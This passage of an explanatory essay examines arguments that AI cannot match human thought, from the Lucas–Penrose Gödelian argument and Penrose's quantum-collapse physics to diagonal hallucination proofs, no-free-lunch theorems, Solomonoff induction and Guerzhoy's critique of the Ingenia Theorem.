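*There is a program p such that a computer with enough memory and time performs X when it runs p.*

This conclusion contradicts the claim that no computer could ever perform X. It is compatible with many narrower claims, such as the claims that no transformer can perform X in a single pass or that no network can learn X from text alone. A language model with unlimited outside memory could run *p*, because such a system is Turing-complete, but somebody would first have to write *p* or find a way of training the model to produce it. The conclusion also doesn't limit how much time or computing power *p* needs, and it would hold even if nobody ever discovered *p*.

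Chess is a useful comparison. Its rules allow only a finite number of games, so in principle a program can play perfectly by working backwards from every possible ending to find the best move in each position. We know this without knowing whether perfect play leads to a win or a draw, and without any prospect of running the program. Chess computers still beat the world champion, using methods that are far from perfect.

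## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and related proofs of limits

Penrose expects to find an uncomputable process in the brain because of a theorem in mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no single set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply yields every truth of arithmetic. People can apparently recognise some of the truths that a given set misses, and Penrose concluded that they can do something no computer can. The philosopher John Lucas had argued the same in 1961. If they are right, the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that no machine could then have all the cognitive abilities of a human. The disagreement is over what people can do, not over Gödel's mathematics.

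### A truth that a reliable program misses

The theorem is easiest to follow in a version about computer programs, which goes back to Turing. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. We number all the programs that take a whole number as input, and write *R*(*q*, *n*) for program *q* running on input *n*. Suppose a program *A* takes *q* and *n* and tries to establish that *R*(*q*, *n*) runs forever, stopping only if it succeeds. *A* may miss some computations that run forever, but we assume it is sound, meaning that whenever it stops, *R*(*q*, *n*) does run forever.

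1. Give *A* the same number twice, so that it computes *A*(*n*, *n*). This procedure needs only one number as input, so it is one of the numbered programs. Call its number *k*. For every *n*, *R*(*k*, *n*) is then the same computation as *A*(*n*, *n*).
2. Use *k* itself as the input. Now *R*(*k*, *k*) is the same computation as *A*(*k*, *k*).
3. Suppose this computation stops. By stopping, *A* reports that *R*(*k*, *k*) runs forever. But *R*(*k*, *k*) has just stopped, so *A* has made a mistake, and a sound program never does.
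4. The computation therefore runs forever, and *A* never reports it.

Anyone who knows that *A* is sound now knows that *R*(*k*, *k*) runs forever, which *A* cannot establish. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, the computations in which a program runs on its own number lie along the diagonal.

It follows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. If such a program existed, it could be changed to stop when its answer was "runs forever" and to loop forever otherwise. The changed program would be a sound *A* that catches every case of a program running forever, which is impossible because every sound *A* misses at least one.

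Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which have axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a machine to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any system *F* that contains enough arithmetic, he could then construct an arithmetical statement *G*(*F*), now called its Gödel sentence, that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*(*F*), so *G*(*F*) is true.

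Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent *F* cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman connects this to *G*(*F*) in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, explaining that even basic arithmetic can prove that *G*(*F*) holds if and only if *F* is consistent. He also notes that one can recast any machine that generates theorems as a formal system, and vice versa, so the theorems apply to machines.

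### Lucas's argument and Turing's reply

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued roughly as follows:

- The arithmetical statements that a machine can produce as true are the ones that some formal system can prove.
- If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence.
- A person can see that this sentence is true.
- So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

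Lucas accepted that engineers would one day be able to build a machine for any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but he denied that one machine could ever produce all such behaviour. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent, the mechanist, first specifies a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that added such sentences automatically and without end would be following some finite rule, so Lucas could apply Gödel's method to the whole machine, including that rule.

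Turing had answered an argument like this eleven years earlier. He agreed that every particular machine has limits, but objected that people had claimed "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has none. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines at once, since another machine might answer it correctly. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds are machines, not whether they are superior to them. He argued that if a mind is a machine, it must be some particular machine, so he only had to find one difference between the mind and each machine that anybody proposes.

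That is a good reply to Turing's remark about beating one machine at a time, but it assumes that a person could see that every machine's Gödel sentence is true, including that of a machine that exactly matched the person. Turing complained that nobody had proved this.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Gödel showed that if *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*) is true. A machine that works by the rules of *F* can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. To establish more than the machine can, a person must also know that *F* is consistent.

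It can be extremely hard to find out whether a formal system is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) gives the example of ordinary arithmetic with one added axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote. Koellner points out that someone who could tell whether each formal system is consistent could also tell whether each computation runs forever. No machine can do that for every computation, so assuming that people can means assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

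A program that matched a whole human mind would be far more complicated than arithmetic with one extra axiom. In a 1967 paper, reprinted as *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the natural conclusion that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Lucas answered in *Satan stultified* (1968) that he had never offered a direct proof, but "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism". This schema works only if the mechanist first proposes a specific machine. Lucas also granted that his conclusion needed some philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

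This defence concedes a good deal, because a mechanist can believe that such a machine exists without naming it, just as someone can be sure that a jar contains a definite number of beans without knowing the number.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. Someone who reasoned by an inconsistent system, he argued, would be willing to say anything, whereas people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He thought a machine that corrected its mistakes in this way would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

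But a machine could answer whether a given program will stop by first saying "runs forever", then running the program and changing its answer if the program stops. It makes at most one mistake about each program, and its final answer is always right. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each studied machines of this kind in 1965. They do not solve the halting problem, because nobody can tell whether an answer of "runs forever" is final. Even so, their final answers include truths that any sound program must miss. The theorem limits machines that never take back an assertion, but people often take back theirs.

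### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he considered everything that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human proof could ever settle. One equation of this type is *x*² = 2*y*² + 1, which has the solution *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

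Suppose that a machine produces exactly the statements that the ideal mathematician can prove. All of them are true, so the corresponding formal system is consistent and therefore cannot prove some true statement. The mathematician cannot prove that statement either, since the machine produces everything the mathematician can prove, and cannot disprove it, since it is true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it.

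Koellner tested this reasoning by writing its assumptions about truth and provability as axioms. He was deliberately generous to Lucas's side, assuming an ideal mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from the axioms. Koellner then distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make about this mathematician.

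| Claim | Can it be true, given the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mathematician can prove. | Yes, as William Reinhardt proved |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does so. | Yes, as Timothy Carlson proved |
| There is a particular machine of which the mathematician knows this. | No, as Reinhardt proved |

Gödel's theorem rules out only the claim in the bottom row, but mechanists need only the claim in the top row. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had confused the two claims. Anyone trying to refute mechanism with Gödel's theorem needs further assumptions.

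Gödel's theorem does support a limit on self-knowledge. The philosopher Haim Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, concludes that if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, then we cannot, even in principle, fully grasp how it works. That limit would not prevent anyone from building such a computer, perhaps by training it as Turing proposed.

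### Penrose's arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose tried to rule out the possibility that mathematicians follow an algorithm they cannot understand. He argued that they break every proof down into simple, obvious steps rather than submit to obscure rules. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he stated his basic conclusion more carefully, saying that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

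The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts that careful conclusion but doesn't think it threatens AI, because the algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to tell. Penrose pictured the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules that mathematicians could inspect one at a time. Chalmers points out that it might instead be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". One could rewrite the simulation as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain. Even when each step of a published proof is simple, the process that found the proof and judged its steps to be simple can be complicated.

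In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) granted that such an algorithm is logically possible but called it far-fetched, because it would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and the ability to do so was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But a general computational capacity to reason and learn could have been just as useful. Playing chess was also of no use to our ancestors, and that does not show that it requires anything beyond computation.

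Penrose also considered robots that learn mathematics. He argued that even if nobody could understand a trained robot, people and robots could know the procedure that produced it, and could derive from the procedure a formal system covering everything the robots can prove. Perhaps they could, but they would also need to know that the system is sound. Engineers who know exactly how they trained a language model cannot tell from the training method whether everything the model asserts is true.

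Penrose said that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that they measure them against an ideal of proof that no algorithm captures. He asked how merely computational beings could have access to such an ideal. They might approach it by revising their answers, as the machine that corrects its answers about programs does. No program can get all of those answers right if it can't change them, but a very simple program gets closer and closer to the right answers by revising.

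Chalmers thought more highly of a different argument in Penrose's 1994 book, which most of the critics had overlooked. It does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all of a mathematician's methods of proof. The mathematician trusts those methods, so on this supposition *F* is sound.
2. Let *F*′ be *F* together with the statement "*F* captures my methods". On the same supposition, *F*′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence *G*(*F*′) is true.
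3. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove *G*(*F*′).
4. But the mathematician has just derived *G*(*F*′) from the supposition, which is exactly the sort of reasoning that *F*′ should contain.
5. So *F* does not capture the mathematician's methods, and neither does any other formal system.

Chalmers came to think that the fault lies in the mathematician's certainty of being sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematician is a computer. The argument uses a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "I do not believe *S*". A reasoner who believed *S* would know that she believed it, and would also have to believe that she did not. She can therefore work out that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe *S*, and so *S* is true. If she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she must conclude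 that *S* is true. But then she believes *S*, so *S* is false and her beliefs are inconsistent.

Penrose answered that the contradiction comes from allowing beliefs about everything, while his argument needs only statements that some particular computation runs forever. A reasoner who asserts nothing else can trust itself without contradiction, because *S* is not a statement of this kind. Penrose is right about this, but for a machine that knew its own program, "I will never assert this sentence" would be a statement about a computation that runs forever, and the contradiction would return. To avoid it, the machine would have to remain unsure of either its program or its soundness. Penrose has not shown that people can avoid the same limitation.

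In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner examined this argument in a formal system where truth can apply to sentences that themselves mention truth, and found it invalid there. Gödel's either-or conclusion still holds, but nobody can prove or refute either half of it within the system, even with stronger assumptions about provability.

The roboticist Hans Moravec criticized Penrose's argument with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake. Penrose called such examples a travesty of his argument, because the sentence is closely related to "This sentence is false" and has nothing to do with arithmetic. Moravec's sentence does not refute Penrose, but it illustrates that being unable to assert something others can see is true does not make a mind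 inferior.

Feferman, like Penrose, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen this view. He corrected several of Penrose's technical statements, while allowing that the errors did not by themselves undermine the case. His own reason for doubting the computational model was that mathematicians find proofs through insight, inspiration and rules of thumb, not by mechanically searching through all possible proofs. That counts against one crude kind of program, but AI systems have since proved famous conjectures without trying every possible proof.

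### Penrose's physics

Penrose believes that thinking is a physical process, so he has to explain how a brain could do what no computer can. He proposes that physics itself contains something uncomputable, and he looks for it where quantum mechanics seems to him incomplete. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there, but a measurement always finds it in one of them. Penrose thinks that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state without any measurement, after a time of about

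*t* = *ħ*/*E*,

where *ħ* is a constant of nature and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between the two positions. An electron could stay in a superposition almost indefinitely, while a cat would collapse at once. He conjectures that no program can compute which state results.

In the mid-1990s, Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed this into a model of the brain. Hameroff suggested that the superpositions occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The two called the process orchestrated objective reduction, "objective" because the collapse needs no observer and "orchestrated" because the cell controls the conditions in the tubes.

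Tegmark estimated that quantum states in the brain last at most about 10^−13 seconds, partly to challenge this model. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the one they proposed. With their corrections, his method gave between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. That is still at least ten times too short for the processes in nerve cells that matter for thought, but they argued that ordered water and charged particles around the tubes might shield the states enough to make up the difference.

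Experiments have given the model some indirect support. In 2024 Michael Wiest and his colleagues reported that rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. This suggests that the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules. But microtubules also transport materials and give cells their shape, so the result does not show that they contain quantum states that matter for thinking. Another team reported in the same year that microtubules give off ultraviolet light more efficiently than their separate building blocks, and explained this as a collective quantum effect. Evidence on the collapse itself is less favourable. In 2020 physicists under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy searched for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce and did not find it, which rules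 out that version but not all others.

None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is uncomputable. Ordinary quantum mechanics is computable, so even long-lasting superpositions in microtubules would not show that the brain does anything uncomputable. Penrose accepts that no direct observation could settle the matter, and he compares it to determinism. Physicists call Newton's mechanics deterministic because of its mathematics, and they trust the mathematics because the theory has passed other tests. They could come to trust an uncomputable theory in the same way, but he says that theory has yet to be discovered.

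The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that physicists could not learn anything of this kind from mathematicians, since everything a person says or writes is finite and some program could produce it. Penrose replied that observations of the planets are finite too, and astronomers still draw conclusions from them. He added that a stored list of answers, besides being impossibly large, would have to be compiled by someone who understood mathematics. These are fair reasons not to treat a list as a good explanation of what mathematicians do, but they do not rule out a compact program that could do the same work.

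### Diagonal proofs about language models

Diagonal arguments remain a popular way of proving limits on AI. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and found that the great majority of those about deduction combine a diagonal step with a form of the liar paradox. They state at the outset that they assume intelligent behaviour is computable, and they do not treat people as an exception.

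Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli applied the method to language models in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024). They count an answer as a hallucination if it differs from the correct one, and they represent the correct answers by a function that assigns one to each question. Suppose that somebody lists all the models of some kind, and lists all possible questions too. The proof then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number says. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might go like this:

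| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The correct answers are computable, because a program can find each one by running the model with the same number as the question and changing its answer. Further training does not prevent these errors, since the list can include every stage of a model's training as a separate entry. If each model appears on the list infinitely often, each is wrong about infinitely many questions.

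The proof assumes nothing about language models except that they are computable and always answer. It applies equally to calculators, search engines and any human whose answers a program could reproduce. The rows of the table could even be people, and each person would be wrong about at least one question, whether or not people are computable. If the theorem showed that language models have a defect that prevents real knowledge, it would show that humans have the same defect.

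It also has little to do with the mistakes that worry users. The theorem implies that for any such list of models there is some set of correct answers on which they all fail, but not that they must fail on the answers people care about, such as the capital of France or the side effects of a medicine. The broader 2025 proof mentioned at the start, that a language model of any size will hallucinate on some queries, uses the same diagonal method and has the same weakness.

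Adam Kalai and three colleagues gave a different, statistical account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by encountering them. Kalai and his colleagues expect that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a model that has had only its initial training on text will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But they deny that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to all others. It would never hallucinate in their sense, because they do not count admitting ignorance as a hallucination. Xu and his colleagues would count it as one whenever the correct answer is something else.

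Kalai and his colleagues think models keep guessing because most tests reward it. When a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Students marked this way learn to guess too. Kalai and his colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 per cent confident, and deducting three points for each mistake. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

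## Arguments that human cognition cannot be learned or modelled

Some critics of AI accept that a program for human cognition exists, and even that a neural network could represent it, but argue that nobody can obtain it, either because finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing or because past behaviour is too poor a guide to what a mind must deal with next. A learner can generalise only when new cases have something in common with the cases it has seen. Obscure birthdays, for example, have to be memorised one by one because knowing some of them does not help to predict the others.

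### Why every learner needs a bias

In 1996, the mathematician David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible task.

Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight settings, and the lamp may be on or off in each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible wirings. A learner sees what happens in six of the settings and has to predict the other two. Four wirings fit what it has seen, because the lamp may be on or off in each of the two remaining settings. In each of these settings, the lamp is on in two of the four wirings and off in the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right half the time on average across those four wirings, even if it always predicts the opposite of what the pattern so far suggests.

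An average over all possible tasks gives each task equal weight, which is an unrealistic model of the world. For example, there are 2^1000 black-and-white pictures with a thousand pixels, and 2^(2^1000) ways to sort them into two groups. Almost none of these ways can be described by a rule much shorter than a complete list of which picture goes in which group. Real tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, do follow shorter rules, and a learner that favours the right kind of rule can do far better than chance.

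This built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. A convolutional network, a design for processing pictures, gets its bias from sliding small detectors over the whole picture. A detector that covers five by five pixels has 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million. The sliding detectors build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way would remove no information, but the network would lose its advantage, and people would do badly on the scrambled pictures too.

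The no-free-lunch theorems apply to learners of every kind, including children, so they cannot show that people can learn something that machines can't. They do mean that anyone making a claim about what a machine can learn has to consider how well the machine's bias suits the task.

### A universal learner that no computer can run

In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner with an extremely broad bias. It considers every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For a sequence *x* of 0s and 1s, the total weight is

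*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights never add up to more than 1. To predict the next digit, the learner compares *M*(*x*0) with *M*(*x*1) and picks the digit with the greater weight.

Suppose the sequence comes from a program of 1,000 bits. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates all the programs that made the same prediction, which held at least half of the remaining weight. But the total weight can never fall below 2^−1000, because the true program is never eliminated. The learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is, and it needs no advance knowledge except that some program produces the data.

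No computer can run this method. Calculating the weights exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so, which would mean solving the halting problem. No computable method can learn every computable sequence either, by another diagonal argument. For any such method, a simple program can run it and always output the digit it did not predict.

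An opponent who could predict a person's guesses could defeat the person in the same way, so this weakness is not specific to machines. People don't learn every computable sequence either. Versions of Solomonoff's method that limit the length and running time of programs are computable, but they are far too slow to be practical, since there are more than 10^300 programs of up to 1,000 bits. Learners that work in practice, including people, consider far fewer possibilities.

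### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to prove that no learning method, whatever its bias, could produce human-like AI in a feasible time. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and that this program may run fast, but they claim that finding it from data is intractable.

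They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia may use any method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Situations are strings of *n* binary digits and behaviours are strings of some fixed length. *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that are human-like in situation *s*. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning:

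*Given an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies*

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left-hand side is the probability that *A* responds to a randomly drawn situation in a human-like way. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to beat it, and *δ*(*n*) is the chance that Ingenia's attempt works. Both *ε*(*n*) and *δ*(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

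This is a very low bar. If two out of eight possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If each situation is described by *n* = 100 digits and the required margin over guessing is 1/*n*², an algorithm would pass by succeeding 25.01 per cent of the time.

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable even so. The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which somebody supplies examples of yes-or-no answers, a number *k*, and a promise that one of two things is true:

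- Some fast program of length at most *k* gives the right answer every time.
- No program of length at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which is true. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the excess over one half is 1/2^100, so either a perfect program exists or no program is of any use. Telling these cases apart can be hard because the examples may look random until somebody finds the program. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The Ingenia Theorem therefore rests on an unproved assumption, as proofs of intractability usually do.

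The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its yes-or-no answers as behaviours, and set *K* = *k*.
3. Run the method many times on the examples, and test each resulting algorithm on new examples.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program does better than chance.

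If a perfect program exists, each run of the method has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats guessing. Even if that chance is only 1 per cent, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted length beats chance, the method cannot find one, and with enough test examples a program is very unlikely to appear to beat chance by luck. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

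Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a feasible way to produce it, and that the theorem rules one out. They say systems that engineers build within the next few decades will be "at best decoys", which may look human-like in easy tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single capacities such as language or reasoning. They add that building the capacities separately would not help, because engineers who could make all the parts and assemble them in a feasible time could make the whole.

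### The distribution in the proof

The trouble is that the letter *D* stands for two different things, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. His objection follows the proof step by step:

1. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of what people do in different situations.
2. They suppose that a method can learn from samples of that distribution.
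3. The proof applies the method to samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a program can sample efficiently.
4. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those samples. Its failure would be compatible with the supposition, so the contradiction that the proof needs does not follow.

One could avoid the problem by requiring the method to work for every efficiently sampleable distribution. The appendix of the 2024 paper does this, and Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can then work. But the proof then shows only that no fast method learns every function that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a message into a short string that looks random. A computer can calculate it quickly, yet nobody expects a network to learn it from examples. To apply the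 theorem to people, one would have to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as such a function.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that computers can already learn. The proof does not depend on any feature of human behaviour, so one can replace "what a person would do" with "the right label for an ImageNet picture" and leave the mathematics unchanged. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that name what a picture shows. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these pictures is intractable, but convolutional networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would make even a much easier task intractable, telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

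Van Rooij and colleagues restrict *D* to distributions that a program can sample efficiently, and Guerzhoy reads both the paper and a public comment by van Rooij as suggesting that this restriction matters. He replies that it is far too weak, because it still allows distributions in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings or chess players ignore the rules of chess.

He compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type can be hard. In the satisfiability problem, the solver must mark each statement in a list true or false so that all the given conditions hold. No known method is fast for every such puzzle, but a fast method always works if no condition mentions more than two statements. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure, and the proof leaves open whether that structure makes it learnable. For the same reason, the theorem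 does not set a lower limit on how hard it is to build human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but they may have made it much harder by requiring a method that works in every case.

They also say that today's AI fails to meet Ingenia's low standard, a claim that goes beyond the theorem even as they understand it. Almost every string of a thousand characters is gibberish, so a program that gave a relevant reply to one ordinary question in a hundred would beat blind guessing by an enormous factor. Language models give relevant replies much more often than that. A defender could answer that intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex. But people also deal only with situations of limited complexity, and a theorem about growth does not by itself determine how much computation those situations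 require.

In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale up to human cognition. They wrote that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They treated the theorem as established and did not answer Guerzhoy's critique, even though it appeared in the same journal as the theorem.

They also warn psychologists not to mistake AI systems for theories of the mind. A news item from Radboud University quotes their comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. This warning does not depend on the theorem, because a program might predict everything people say without helping psychologists understand how they come to say it.

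### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not rule out a better proof, but he describes three barriers to one. The first is that a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. Saying that human behaviour is complicated would not be enough. One might try to show that it is almost arbitrary, in some exact sense, but Guerzhoy thinks the evidence suggests it is not.

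A second approach is to look for one part of human behaviour that no machine could learn, which avoids having to describe all of it. People can follow algorithms, for instance, so perhaps they can compute functions that are as hard to learn as a hash function. But human working memory is small, so people would need pen and paper for most such calculations. If the training data include these written steps, the task may become much easier, just as written steps help a transformer with parity. Without them, the task may be unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but this is hardly a limit on artificial intelligence.

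It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use published ones, perhaps available as computer programs in the training data. A machine could then learn the algorithm from the program without having to reconstruct it from the answers.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias. Even if a blind search through all programs would take forever, a real learner tries some programs before others, and that order might happen to suit human cognition. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover a good enough bias, but he knows of no proof that we can't. He also says that he has not proved the opposite of the theorem's headline claim, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

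### The argument from evolution

Children learn language in a feasible time, so they must have a suitable bias. If learning with such a bias is feasible but finding the bias is intractable, that raises the question of how our ancestors came to have it. Guerzhoy bases an argument on this question in his 2026 taxonomy. He starts from the physicalist view that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or the appearance of people was an exponentially unlikely event.

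Guerzhoy thinks that a physicalist forced to choose should doubt that P ≠ NP rather than believe in such an unlikely event, because some computer scientists already doubt that P ≠ NP. He concludes that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question. But a physicalist can instead conclude that producing language users is not intractable, which requires no surprising view about P and NP.

If language required one particular combination of genes out of 2^1000, evolution would almost certainly not have found it by random search, even with resources that a sceptic might say no laboratory can match. As a rough estimate, if 10^30 cells were alive at every moment of the past four billion years and each divided once a day, there would have been about 1.5 × 10^42 divisions, or 2^140. If each division tried one combination at random, the chance of success would be about 1 in 2^860.

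The reply works better if the problem is easier. With 2^130 combinations, a blind search by dividing cells would probably succeed. A computer that performed 10^27 operations, or about 2^90, could test only about a trillionth of the combinations, even if each test took a single operation. So evolution might have managed by brute force something that engineers lack the computing power to repeat.

However, natural selection builds on partial successes, as training a network does, rather than searching blindly. Engineers can also study the brains of people who already use language and draw on the enormous amount of text they have written, neither of which existed when language evolved. We therefore can't tell which task is harder by comparing the number of trials.

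Guerzhoy himself mentions another reply, which appeals to a selection effect. Only creatures like us can ask how language arose, so we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. If language users arise on one planet in 10^100 and the universe contains 10^200 planets, they will arise on many, and the inhabitants of each may think their existence shows that language evolves easily. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because our existence alone cannot show that the evolution of language was likely.

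But the selection effect applies only to the origin of language. It does not explain why millions of children learn to talk every year. A human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it would fit into less than a gigabyte. Together with a living cell to read it, a body and a few years of experience, that is enough to produce a fluent speaker. A fairly compact starting point for learning language therefore exists. The evolution of language does not settle whether engineers can find one that works in a computer.

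### Complex systems and non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith argue, without relying on complexity theory, that nobody can construct the mathematical models that a machine with human intelligence would need. They reason that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model, no amount of computation will help.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, and it has no fixed set of possible states. Human beings and their social and natural environment are complex systems in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith regard conversation as a good example because the speakers' intentions keep shifting as they talk.

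The mathematical core of their argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process *X*(*t*) is ergodic if its average over a long time equals the average over many copies of it at one time, written *E*[*X*]:

lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*] as *T* → ∞.

Rolling one die six thousand times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling six thousand dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles on a value.
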